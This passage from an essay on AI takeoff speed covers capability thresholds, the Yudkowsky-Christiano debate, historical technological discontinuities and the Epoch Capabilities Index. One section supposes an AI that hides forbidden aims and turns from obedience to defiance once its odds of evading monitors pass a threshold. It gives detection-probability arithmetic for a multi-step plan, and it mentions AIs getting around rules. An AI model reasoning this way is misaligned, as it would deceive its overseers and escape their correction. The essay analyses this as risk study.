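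How sudden the effect is depends heavily on whether someone can check the work along the way. Suppose a person inspects the 100-step task after every ten steps and sends back any block with a mistake. An AI with 90 percent accuracy per step needs about 29 inspections to finish. One with 99 percent accuracy needs about 11, and one with 99.9 percent needs about 10. Without inspections, the three AIs complete almost none, 37 percent and 90 percent of their attempts. The weakest is useless alone but could save time for someone who can inspect its work quickly. With inspections, most of the gain comes between 90 and 99 percent accuracy, before the AI can work reliably by itself.

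Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) that an AI can be valuable without being good at every part of a job because people can supply the abilities it lacks, whereas an animal has to manage every part of its life or die. This supports the effect claim for most office work, but less so where mistakes are irreversible or the work goes too fast for anyone to inspect. If a person must also check an AI's work every ten steps, its use can't grow faster than the supply of inspectors, but thousands of copies can run once it needs no supervision.

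### Humans and chimpanzees

Long tasks are one source of thresholds, and Yudkowsky thinks intelligence itself is another. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago, and their brains have the same main parts. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of human "brain tech" but less than 10 percent as much effect on their environment. If ability and effect rose together, he argues, some apes should be able to learn to drive with only ten times the human accident rate.

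He infers that there is a core of general ability. Evolution selected our ancestors for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same mental abilities also worked for nuclear engineering. Since evolution changes relatively few genes at a time, a fairly small alteration to an ape's brain must have made work in many fields possible at once. A project that found the equivalent for AI might go from having a collection of useful tools to having a general scientist with one modest design change.

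Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for science, whereas engineers will be trying to make AI useful. Science and technology have little to do with a chimpanzee's daily life, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at both could have gone unused for a long time. Evolution also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation, even if their group gains a lot. He expects engineers to adopt any simple change that helps as soon as they can, while the rest of the system is still crude and the change has only a modest effect. If generality is so valuable, he also expects them to accept a slower or more expensive AI to get it, so the first general AI should be weaker than a human.

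In 2018, in remarks collected as *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Yudkowsky wrote that hominids quickly got better at science, and that he didn't intuitively see why this argument was undercut by the fact that evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability. In his view, the human case is evidence about which designs are possible, regardless of what evolution was selecting for. In 2021 he granted that the first general AI would very plausibly be less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain. But he argued that its owners could make it a hundred times larger by buying a hundred times as many chips, and he saw no reason to expect several years between the first success and something far stronger. He also accepted that current training methods might take a different route from evolution's, though not necessarily a smoother one.

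Ngo tried to put numbers on the disagreement. He focused on culture, the knowledge that animals pass to one another, because so much intellectual work builds on what other people have found. He gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture. He later explained that by "simple" he meant changes that selection specifically for early forms of culture could produce in perhaps 100,000 years. He gave only a 30 percent chance that AI researchers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. Christiano's reply seems to require both claims to be true, and if the two are independent, the chance of that is 15 percent. When a reader pointed this out, Ngo said he had changed his overall view only slightly, because that deep into an argument he was no longer confident that he was considering the right things.

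His doubts about chimpanzees rest partly on a version of the chained-steps example. If each animal copies a skill correctly 95 percent of the time, the skill survives about twice as many handovers on average as it would at 90 percent. Culture could therefore be nearly useless to a species until its members were good at copying, and then quickly become very valuable. In that case the leap would come from the nature of intelligence, and engineers might run into it too. A reader objected that catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so the number of skills a species can pass on might grow gradually even if each one has a sharp threshold. Ngo called this a good point but thought copying mattered more when skills build on each other.

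Ngo's doubts about researchers come partly from history. The field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. Computing power keeps growing while an idea is overlooked, so the idea may have a much larger effect once somebody tries it. Developers also don't select directly for usefulness. They train a model on something they can measure, such as predicting text, and hope that the resulting skills carry over to other work. This makes their process more like evolution than Christiano's reply suggests. Ngo concluded that the reply was plausible "but far from fully convincing".

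Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, defended Christiano in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He imagined a physicist who studies for years and then picks up abstract algebra quickly because a problem in relativity requires it. A graph of the physicist's skill at algebra would show a jump, but only because the physicist hadn't been trying to learn algebra before. He thought that evolution, similarly, hadn't been selecting for culture. He expected AI progress to be continuous even if engineers searched as clumsily as evolution, as long as they kept judging their systems by their usefulness. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, also argues that the human leap had causes specific to evolution.

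Christiano's reply explains how a leap could have happened in our ancestors even if one isn't likely in AI. But it depends on engineers recognising the important change while its effect is still small, and Ngo's point about text prediction is a good reason to doubt that they always will.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the argument more cautiously in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer "Probably" on the page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* They point out that a human brain is only three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's and reached that size in small steps. But they say nobody knows which change mattered, so nobody can tell how far AI is from a similar threshold. Crossing it might take a model three or four times larger, or a new design and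 another decade of research. What AI lacks could also be something hominids always had, such as good long-term memory.

By the figures on the If Anyone Builds It page, which include an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That equals five or six successive increases, each proportionally as large as the difference in brain size between chimpanzees and humans. AI improved greatly over those years, but no single increase had the effect that the change in brain size seems to have had on our ancestors. This counts somewhat against the idea that size alone triggers a sudden jump in ability, though a network's parameter count is a poor match for brain volume. The page also suggests that a laboratory that found the last missing piece might "separate from the pack", as humans did from other animals. It adds that the book's main conclusion,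 that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doesn't require any threshold.

### Thresholds in the AI's surroundings

An AI that improves smoothly can have a sudden effect because of external conditions such as regulations. Suppose a country licenses driverless lorries only if they crash less often than human drivers. Lorries that crash twice as often, or even 1.1 times as often, would earn nothing, but a slight further improvement would open the whole market to them. If rules like this cover as much of the economy as Yudkowsky thinks, they could block the effects of every moderate improvement until some AI is capable enough to get around them.

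A licensing rule applies to every company, so a second manufacturer can pass the same test as soon as its lorries are good enough. If the regulator takes two years to decide, slower companies may catch up before the leader has sold anything. But an AI that evades the rules might also be able to stop others from catching up.

Fear of detection could also create a threshold. An AI might want something its developers would forbid and expect them to shut it down if they noticed. If getting caught would be nine times as bad for the AI as success would be good, acting is worthwhile only when its chance of going unnoticed is above 90 percent. That chance might rise from 89 to 91 percent over several months, with no visible change in ability, and the AI's best choice would switch from complete obedience to defiance. The chance of going unnoticed could also rise steeply. If a plan has 100 steps and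 monitors have a 1 percent chance of noticing each one, they will catch the plan 63 percent of the time. If the chance per step falls to 0.1 percent, that drops to about 10 percent.

This is an argument about incentives, and it doesn't show that any AI has such aims. It also assumes the AI is patient and judges its own chances well. An AI that overestimated its chances would act too early and give its developers a warning. If many systems were in use and their estimates varied, some would probably make that mistake.

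Yudkowsky expects sensible owners of a powerful AI to hold it back. If they do, outsiders will see months of progress all at once when the owners use it.

### What a threshold does to each claim

The precursor claim holds in almost all of these cases. Our ancestors had slightly smaller brains before they had larger ones, and the lorry that just fails the test comes before the one that passes. An ability that appears suddenly during training comes closest to an exception. The version saved shortly before is also a precursor, but it lacks the ability. Testing it might not have warned anyone, and the developers might have had little time to test it.

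A small improvement can have a sudden effect when it takes an AI past a threshold, though usually only on the tasks that share that threshold. Tasks differ in length, in the reliability they need and in the rules that govern them, so an improving AI should reach their thresholds at different times. For the whole economy or the balance of military power to change at once, many tasks would have to depend on the same missing ability. A core of general ability would be one example, and the power to override rules and monitors would be another. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano is about whether AI has such a common threshold, and the human case is the main evidence that it might.

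A rival can cross a threshold soon after the leader. If two projects are on the same path six months apart, the second reaches every threshold six months after the first. Chimpanzees didn't follow humans across, but unlike a rival project, they weren't trying to catch up and couldn't read the leader's research or hire its staff. The threshold makes the six months more valuable, because during that time the leader has something that nobody else can match. A lorry manufacturer could do little with that lead except sell some lorries. A project whose AI could suddenly do the work of thousands of researchers might use it to move further ahead, or to stop the second project from reaching the threshold.

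## How often inventions arrive without a close rival

The history of technology offers some evidence on how often an invention jumps ahead of its trend and how long its inventor then goes without a close rival. Researchers have studied the first question far more carefully than the second. The main study is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which a small team kept extending until 2020 to find out how likely a sudden jump in AI is.

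### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measured every jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. It divided the gain since the previous record by that yearly rate, then subtracted the years that had passed. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. If a new machine now reaches 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate, longer ones large, and both kinds "substantial".

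Until 1858 a message from New York to London went by ship and took more than a week. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the first working transatlantic telegraph cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. At that rate, a 140-character message of about 25 words would take around four hours, making the cable some 56 times as fast as a ship. A 1,400-word letter would take nearly ten days, about as long as by ship. If ships had gained 2.5 percent of their 1858 speed every year, they would have needed 2,200 years to match the cable's speed for the short message. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* estimates the jump at 2,085 years of progress. The cable failed after six weeks, and its successor in 1866 brought another jump, of 1,335 years.

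The result depends heavily on what one measures. The cable was no improvement for letters longer than 1,400 words. Measured by the amount of information sent multiplied by the distance it travels, telecommunications made no jump of even ten years' progress between 1840 and 2015.

The measured size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. If the power of explosives had been doubling every 500 years, this was a jump of about 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts estimates about 7,000 years. Assuming linear growth instead gives three million years.

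### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts examined 38 trends from 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial jump, and 15 had a large one. But many of the trends were short, noisy or irregular, so a point far from the fitted line wasn't very surprising. Grace therefore judged which jumps were clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend, and called those "robust". Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

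| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
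| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives by weight | About 7,000 |
| Soviet R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Four of the ten jumps concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, so the ten are not independent pieces of evidence. The *Great Eastern* is also a doubtful entry. The size of the Royal Navy's largest ships had been following a curve that accelerated towards infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern*'s jump shrinks from 400 years of progress to 11 or 13 when measured against that curve.

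Twelve of the 38 trends had a large, robust jump, but that share probably overstates how common such jumps are across all technologies. The team started from around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been sudden, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, so the sample was skewed toward trends with jumps. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound, and even that is uncertain because the team followed some trends for only part of their history.

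The rate also looks very different when measured by time than by share of progress. On average, a trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, which would mean a 1 percent chance of one in any given decade. But these jumps made up 14 percent of the progress in an average trend. If AI goes through centuries' worth of ordinary progress in a few years, the second figure is more relevant. Selection bias inflates both figures. Grace came to think that big jumps were more common than she had believed, though still fairly rare.

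Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by reviewing 50 technologies that he thought were a random enough sample, from candle making to spaceflight. He judged that 12 of them (24 percent) had plausibly had a big discontinuity at some point. He posted the list under *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a 2021 discussion among AI researchers. Unlike AI Impacts, he didn't fit trends to data, and several entries are open to dispute. For example, he listed the MOSFET, the type of transistor in modern chips, as a possible big jump. Other commenters replied that it was at first slower and less reliable than the older type, and that computations per dollar kept growing at about the same rate when it appeared in 1959.

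Rohin Shah thought 24 percent was a reasonable estimate of the chance of a jump at some point in a field's history, but he put the chance for AI far below 5 percent, before allowing for mistakes in his own reasoning. Researchers have worked on AI for over 60 years, so they have probably already made many of the easy discoveries. The disputed forecast is also much more specific, because it concerns a jump around the arrival of human-level AI. If a field's history had ten stages and a jump were equally likely in each, a 24 percent chance overall would mean less than 3 percent for any one of them. However, jumps may be more likely at the stage when a technology first becomes good enough to use, and opponents of gradualism think human-level AI is such a stage.

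### What the jumps had in common

Most of the jumps AI Impacts found were in things that nobody was mainly trying to improve. Of 88 substantial jumps, 73 were in what it calls product features, such as a ship's size or a building's height, which are good to have but are not the point of the product. The team also followed six trends in how well a product did its main job and found no large jump in any of them.

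The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its owners never filled the holds, and they ran it at a loss for years before selling it. The Paris Gun, which the Germans used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired shells about 25 miles high, far higher than any earlier shell or balloon had gone. It was hardly accurate enough to hit anything smaller than a city, and its barrel wore out quickly. Grace suggests that shooting so high may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth doing. Such jumps are weak evidence against gradualism about AI, because Christiano's forecast is about qualities that many people are paying to improve.

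Atlantic flight is a more worrying case because speed mattered. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest ocean liners averaged by about 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ships, too little for AI Impacts to count as a discontinuity. By the time an aeroplane could fly that far, in 1919, sixteen years of improvement had made it about four times as fast as the best liner, and all of that improvement entered the Atlantic speed record in one day.

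Rockets made a similar jump in the speed of crossing an ocean in 1957. A missile that coasts most of the way must leave at a very high speed to get across, so the first one to succeed was bound to be faster than every bomber. Grace notes that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this. The jump would have surprised only someone who tracked the record for ocean crossings and ignored rockets that could not yet make the trip.

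Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the growth rate. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the ceramic superconductors and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. A laboratory six months behind would have been 0.2 degrees short of the record at the old rate and almost 3 degrees short at the new one. Grace calls the link between jumps and growth rates a quick observation that somebody should check.

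### How long the first inventor stayed alone

AI Impacts measured how far each invention advanced beyond earlier technology, which is different from how far its inventor was ahead of rivals. The atomic bomb equaled about 7,000 years of progress in explosives at the earlier rate, yet the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. The Soviet R-7 missile was a jump of about 500 years, and the United States first launched its own intercontinental missile, the Atlas, the same year. An American group's 1987 superconductor was a jump of 140 years, and a group in Beijing reported the same kind of material within weeks.

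In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tabulated several strategic technology races, mostly from the Cold War. The dates below are for successful tests or flights, except in the last row, which gives deployment dates.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
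| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

Small changes in definition can change these lags substantially. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and counting that test would cut the second lag to nine months. The first American in space did not reach orbit, so if the achievement is defined as putting a person into orbit, the lag grows from three weeks to ten months.

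The table also has a selection problem, in the opposite direction from AI Impacts'. It covers technology races, which by definition involve at least two parties that badly wanted the same thing. It can therefore show how quickly a rich and determined opponent can follow, but not how often an invention has no such opponent. Even these races had few competitors. After the Soviet Union and the United States, no country put a person into space with its own rocket until China did in 2003.

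If nobody wants to follow, the second success can take a very long time even when the first inventor had no special ability. Apparently nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years, because there was no demand for one. The businessman Cyrus Field led the attempts that produced both the first Atlantic cable and the second, which came eight years later, and most of the delay came from a lack of support. By contrast, several crews were preparing to fly the Atlantic for a newspaper's prize in 1919, so the winners had close rivals when they took off.

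Bostrom compared such lags with the length of a takeoff. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a week, a project four months behind won't have started its own takeoff when the leader finishes. If it takes ten years, a project four years behind will be in the middle of its own takeoff by then. If lags are like those in past races, a leader could easily have no close rivals in a fast takeoff and would probably have some in a slow one. The comparison assumes that the follower's delay stays the same while everything else speeds up. But AI that speeds up the leader's research might also speed up the follower's, which would shrink the lag.

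### Yudkowsky's argument from secrets

The investor Peter Thiel uses "secret" to mean an important fact that people could discover but few have. Yudkowsky thinks gradualism assumes that no such secrets will remain on the way to powerful AI. Everyone with money would have to know which approach leads there and what it would produce, and already be pursuing it. He says such a world is possible but isn't ours. In that world, he thinks, mRNA vaccine factories would have been ready before Covid, because somebody would have worked out how much they would be worth in a pandemic.

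Yudkowsky gives several examples besides AlphaGo of big advances that came from a part of a large field where few people were working. The Wright brothers' budget was tiny compared with total spending on better ways to travel, and the first atomic pile was a small part of military research. The inventor of Bitcoin, still unidentified, beat a whole industry of payment companies. He adds that regulation makes such leaps more likely. Earlier digital money such as e-gold had run into legal trouble, so a version 10 percent better would have been no use, and only a design that could work without permission had a chance.

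The Wrights seem to have known things that their competitors didn't. According to a commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, one of these was how to learn to fly. A pilot who starts by taking off in a powered aeroplane will probably die, because landing is harder than taking off, so the brothers tethered an aeroplane without an engine and flew it like a kite until they could control it. They were also convinced that flight was possible, which was hard to prove without building the machine. But this knowledge didn't give them lasting control. They won a patent in 1906 and, in the commenter's view, lost their technical lead while they sued their competitors. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew an aeroplane in Paris that autumn, less than three years after their first flight.

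Several people can also discover a secret independently at about the same time. Until the 1970s, cryptographers didn't know whether two strangers could agree on a secret code while somebody listened to everything they said. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method in 1976. Researchers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had already found one but kept it secret, and Ralph Merkle, then a student, had independently devised a weaker scheme. Diffie had thought the problem was impossible. According to another commenter, Diffie said he hadn't read Merkle's work and knew only that somebody called Merkle disagreed with him, which bothered him enough to keep him working on it. Rivals may therefore need no more help than a rumour that something is possible.

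Yudkowsky's favourite recent examples are both from DeepMind. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Two years earlier, Bostrom had extrapolated from the progress of amateur programs and suggested that such a win might take about a decade. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, startled specialists at the end of 2020 with results far better than any other group's. Yudkowsky accepts that its parts had precedents scattered around the field, but he thinks only DeepMind had the skill to put so many of them together.

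DeepMind's lead lasted about a year in Go and seven or eight months in protein structure prediction. By early 2017 Fine Art, a Go program from the Chinese company Tencent, was beating top professionals in online games. In July 2021 an academic group released RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy by drawing on DeepMind's public statements about the system's design. Both cases are good evidence that a single laboratory can outdo a whole field, but they give little reason to expect it to stay ahead once others know what is possible.

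Yudkowsky also doubts that a crowded field must contain somebody nearly as good as the leader. There are billions of people, all built to nearly the same design, yet he says Steve Jobs couldn't find anyone 90 percent as good as himself to take over Apple, even though Jobs could offer almost any reward. If people that able are so rare, Yudkowsky sees little reason to expect AI projects to be more closely matched. He had also hoped his own writings would produce successors to himself, and he thinks they largely failed to do so.

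Richard Ngo asked for a source on Jobs's search, and the source turned out to be a friend's recollection. Ngo also pointed out that Apple's share price looked very healthy. The larger weakness in the comparison is that nobody can copy Jobs's judgement, whereas a company that learns how a rival trained its model can use the same method. Much of what AI projects know can be copied this way, but some of it, such as the skill Yudkowsky credits to DeepMind, is harder to copy.

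### Christiano's answer

Christiano attributes AlphaGo's leap to a large laboratory taking over from lone programmers, and estimates that the leap was roughly in line with earlier progress. Go players measure differences in strength in "stones", the number of extra pieces a weaker player needs for an even game. Programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980. The AlphaGo of October 2015 was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, and one of those stones came from using more computing power during play.

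The leap came with its successors, the strongest of which, in 2017, DeepMind rated about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the earlier trend. Christiano deducted at least two years for extra hardware, and suspected that ratings based on a program's games against versions of itself exaggerate the differences. His initial guess was about five years ahead, but he finally settled on ten, the smallest jump AI Impacts would call moderate.

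Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a measure of progress in Go. He thought going from a strong amateur to a top professional in four years was an enormous leap, and he wondered whether someone had afterwards picked the one measure that made it look smooth. Christiano answered that the graph he was using dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. The graph's measure was therefore not chosen in hindsight, but a stone may still represent a much larger gain in skill near the top of the game than near the bottom.

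Christiano claims more broadly that a new technology usually starts as an *innovation*, with few people and little money, and becomes an *industry* as it starts to matter. Few people competed with the Wright brothers in 1903 because there was little to gain. Their aeroplane had to get much better before it was useful, and by then many firms were building aeroplanes. On this view, secrets exist, but mostly where they aren't yet worth much, and heavy investment uses them up as the field grows. He thought deep learning was becoming an industry in this way.

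Christiano more or less admits that the atomic bomb fits this argument badly, and he calls it the outer limit of what he finds plausible for AI. Its first version had an enormous effect, and the work was not neglected, since the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Christiano points out that the country that built it accounted for roughly 35 percent of the world's munitions spending, and he doesn't think that is a coincidence. But this means that heavy spending produced the lead. Investment keeps rivals close when several of them can afford it. If one government or company can spend on a scale nobody else can match, more money may widen its lead.

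The atomic bomb may have been unusually powerful because the theory came first. Physicists could calculate how much energy a given mass might release, and they designed the device to get near that limit. By contrast, Thomas Savery built the first commercial steam engine in 1698, but Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of steam engines' efficiency only in 1824, so the early engines wasted nearly all their fuel and improved by trial and error for more than a century. AI is somewhere in between. Developers can forecast fairly well how a larger model will do at predicting text, but they have no theory from which to work out what it will then be able to do, or how far their present methods are from the best possible ones.

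Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks such comparisons are mostly irrelevant. If an alien had told people in 1800 that new physics would one day destroy cities, he argues, studying ships and telescopes would have taught them little about the size of the explosion. No law of nature requires the first version of a technology to be weak. He adds that general intelligence has already taken over the world once, in humans, which no invention has done.

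Shah agreed that new physics would be a good reason to set the historical record aside. He saw no equivalent in AI, because he expected human-level AI to be a better version of existing neural networks. Until someone identifies one, he would start from how technologies usually behave, just as one would assume a stranger has no fake skeleton in her house until learning that she loves Halloween. How much weight the 38 trends deserve therefore depends partly on the argument about a core of general ability, which can't be settled from history alone.

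### Many small lumps

Hanson argues against a lone winner on the grounds that most of the value of innovation comes from a very large number of small improvements, while large ones are rare and contribute only a modest share. One good idea can put a team ahead of its immediate competitors, but to get ahead of the whole world, the team would need an idea worth more than everything everyone else discovers in the meantime.

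Suppose a field makes 1,000 equally useful improvements a year, and one team with a tenth of the researchers finds 100 of those improvements. It keeps its 100 secret and uses the 900 that the others publish. At the end of the year the others are 100 improvements behind, which they can make up in about six weeks. Now suppose one of the team's improvements is worth 900 ordinary ones. The others will need a year to make up for that one alone, unless they discover it too.

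AI Impacts' figures give Hanson some support. In a collection of trends that the team had chosen for its jumps, large, robust jumps accounted for 14 percent of progress in the average trend, so at least 86 percent came in smaller or less clear-cut steps. But in the 12 trends that had such a jump, jumps accounted for 38 percent of progress, so the overall average understates how much they mattered in those fields.

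The small-lumps picture also assumes that each improvement is useful without the others. If 20 techniques work only in combination, they make one large lump, however small each one is. This is close to what Yudkowsky thinks happened with AlphaFold 2. And the more a team keeps secret, the fewer of its improvements others can build on. In the example above, if nobody published anything, the team could use only its own 100 improvements and none of the world's 900, but its competitors couldn't use each other's improvements either, so the largest team would lead even though no single discovery was large.

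### Which kind of field AI has become

Development of the most capable AI models looks very different from computer Go before AlphaGo. By 2026 several large companies in the United States and China were spending heavily on broadly similar neural networks, and customers were already paying to use them. In Christiano's terms, this is much more an industry than an innovation. An improvement as large as AlphaGo's would now have to go beyond everything that thousands of well-paid researchers had already tried.

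AI projects are concentrated on one approach, however, and Yudkowsky's argument was always about the less crowded ones. He allows that powerful AI could come from the crowded approach. This sounds to him less like the history of technology he knows, but he adds that historians may have preferred the more interesting cases. That warning fairly applies to his own examples, because small improvements, such as those in batteries, are common but rarely written about.

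A large field also has areas where few people work, such as an unfashionable training method or a new kind of memory. If an idea from one of these areas needed an enormous amount of computing power, its discoverers would have to work for, or with, one of the few companies that own enough chips, and the others would probably have slightly weaker systems built on older methods. A discovery that made powerful AI cheap would be a bigger problem for the gradualist view, because spending on chips would then be a poor guide to who was ahead, and the leader might be a group that none of the large companies had thought to watch.

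## Has AI ability risen smoothly or in jumps?

To find out whether AI ability has jumped, researchers need a measure that stays useful for years. They usually test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but a new benchmark often goes from too hard to too easy within a year or two.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, gets around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model gets a number C for its capability. Each benchmark gets a number D for its difficulty and a number α for its slope, which is high if the questions are all about equally hard. The predicted score is

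score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and one far above it should score nearly 100 percent. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the real scores. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

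Epoch AI published the scores behind an early version of the index, and that version shows how using the index differs from following one test. OTIS Mock AIME consists of competition math problems, and FrontierMath is much harder.

| Model | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 139 | 74% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 87% | 25% |

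The step from the first model to the second is very large on the competition problems, and the step from the second to the third is small. The second step is the larger one on FrontierMath, and the two steps are nearly equal on the index.

Epoch AI gives most scores a 90 percent interval, calculated by resampling its data 500 times and recomputing the index each time. In the data of 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5 (interval 159.3 to 165.8). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9), so it is unclear which model was better. The intervals reflect how much a score depends on which results happen to be in the data. They don't account for errors that affect all the results, such as developers training their models to do well on popular benchmarks, or benchmarks leaving out most of what people do at work.

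Scores also change when Epoch adds data. The same model, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 134.9 in the early version and 140.6 in September 2026. Its old score lies outside its new interval.

### Ability has no natural unit

Unlike a ship's speed, capability points have no natural zero and no units that anyone can check. Doubling every C and D while halving every α leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does adding 100 to every C and D. Epoch AI therefore had to choose two values to fix the scale, and it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The higher score doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable. Epoch AI says absolute values are meaningless by themselves, but that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

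Even that depends on the assumed S-shaped curve. If someone stretched the top of the ability scale and changed the curve to match, the predicted scores would be exactly the same, but a straight trend would bend upwards. Stanford AIMS Lab notes more generally that giving each model a number is not yet measuring it. A bathroom scale and a leaderboard both produce numbers, but people trust only the scale's for arithmetic.

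Progress can look steady or explosive depending on the unit. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks that AI models could complete with 50 percent reliability, as measured by METR. At that ratio, a steady gain of 14 points a year means the tasks get about seven times longer every year.

But stretching the scale can't change the order in which models reached a given level. It is therefore safer to measure a jump by how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce it, as AI Impacts did for ships and explosives. If no other model has reached the new level yet, even this requires guessing the trend's shape.

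Another objection is that a single number can't describe a model's abilities. In the index's favour, Epoch AI found that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.79 within a field and 0.68 across fields. But Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four ability scores instead of one, partly because some tests are easy for people and hard for AI. For the argument about takeoff, the main danger of using one number is that the average can nearly hide a large jump in one important ability.

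The index is also least reliable for the newest models, where a jump would matter most. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark distinguishes well only between models whose ability is close to its difficulty. Few benchmarks are hard enough to do this for the newest models.

### The acceleration of 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first "reasoning" models. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

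There was also a jump at the start. The best score before September 2024 was 130.0, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, and o1-mini reached 136.6 less than three months later. At the earlier rate that gain would have taken about 13 months, so o1-mini came roughly ten months early. AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years' progress. The next record, OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, added another 6 points. Since then, no new record in Epoch's data has beaten the last by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at the newer rate.

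Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the acceleration was real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the data, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted the next six months. It did this for four measures of ability, which were the ECI, METR's task lengths, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a test in which models write programs to solve unusual machine-learning problems. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictor across them was a pair of straight lines, with a sudden rise where the reasoning models begin and a slope two to three times steeper afterwards.

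A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 scores best, showing no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained them much for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. But the other three measures lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. Progress may not have sped up as much in abilities that are harder to check.

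Ho and colleagues had already found a break in the trend in April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models, when the slope rose 1.95-fold. Their method also detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. The 2026 test is stronger evidence because it evaluated the curves by their predictions and found the same pattern in several measures.

### Does a steeper slope count as a discontinuity?

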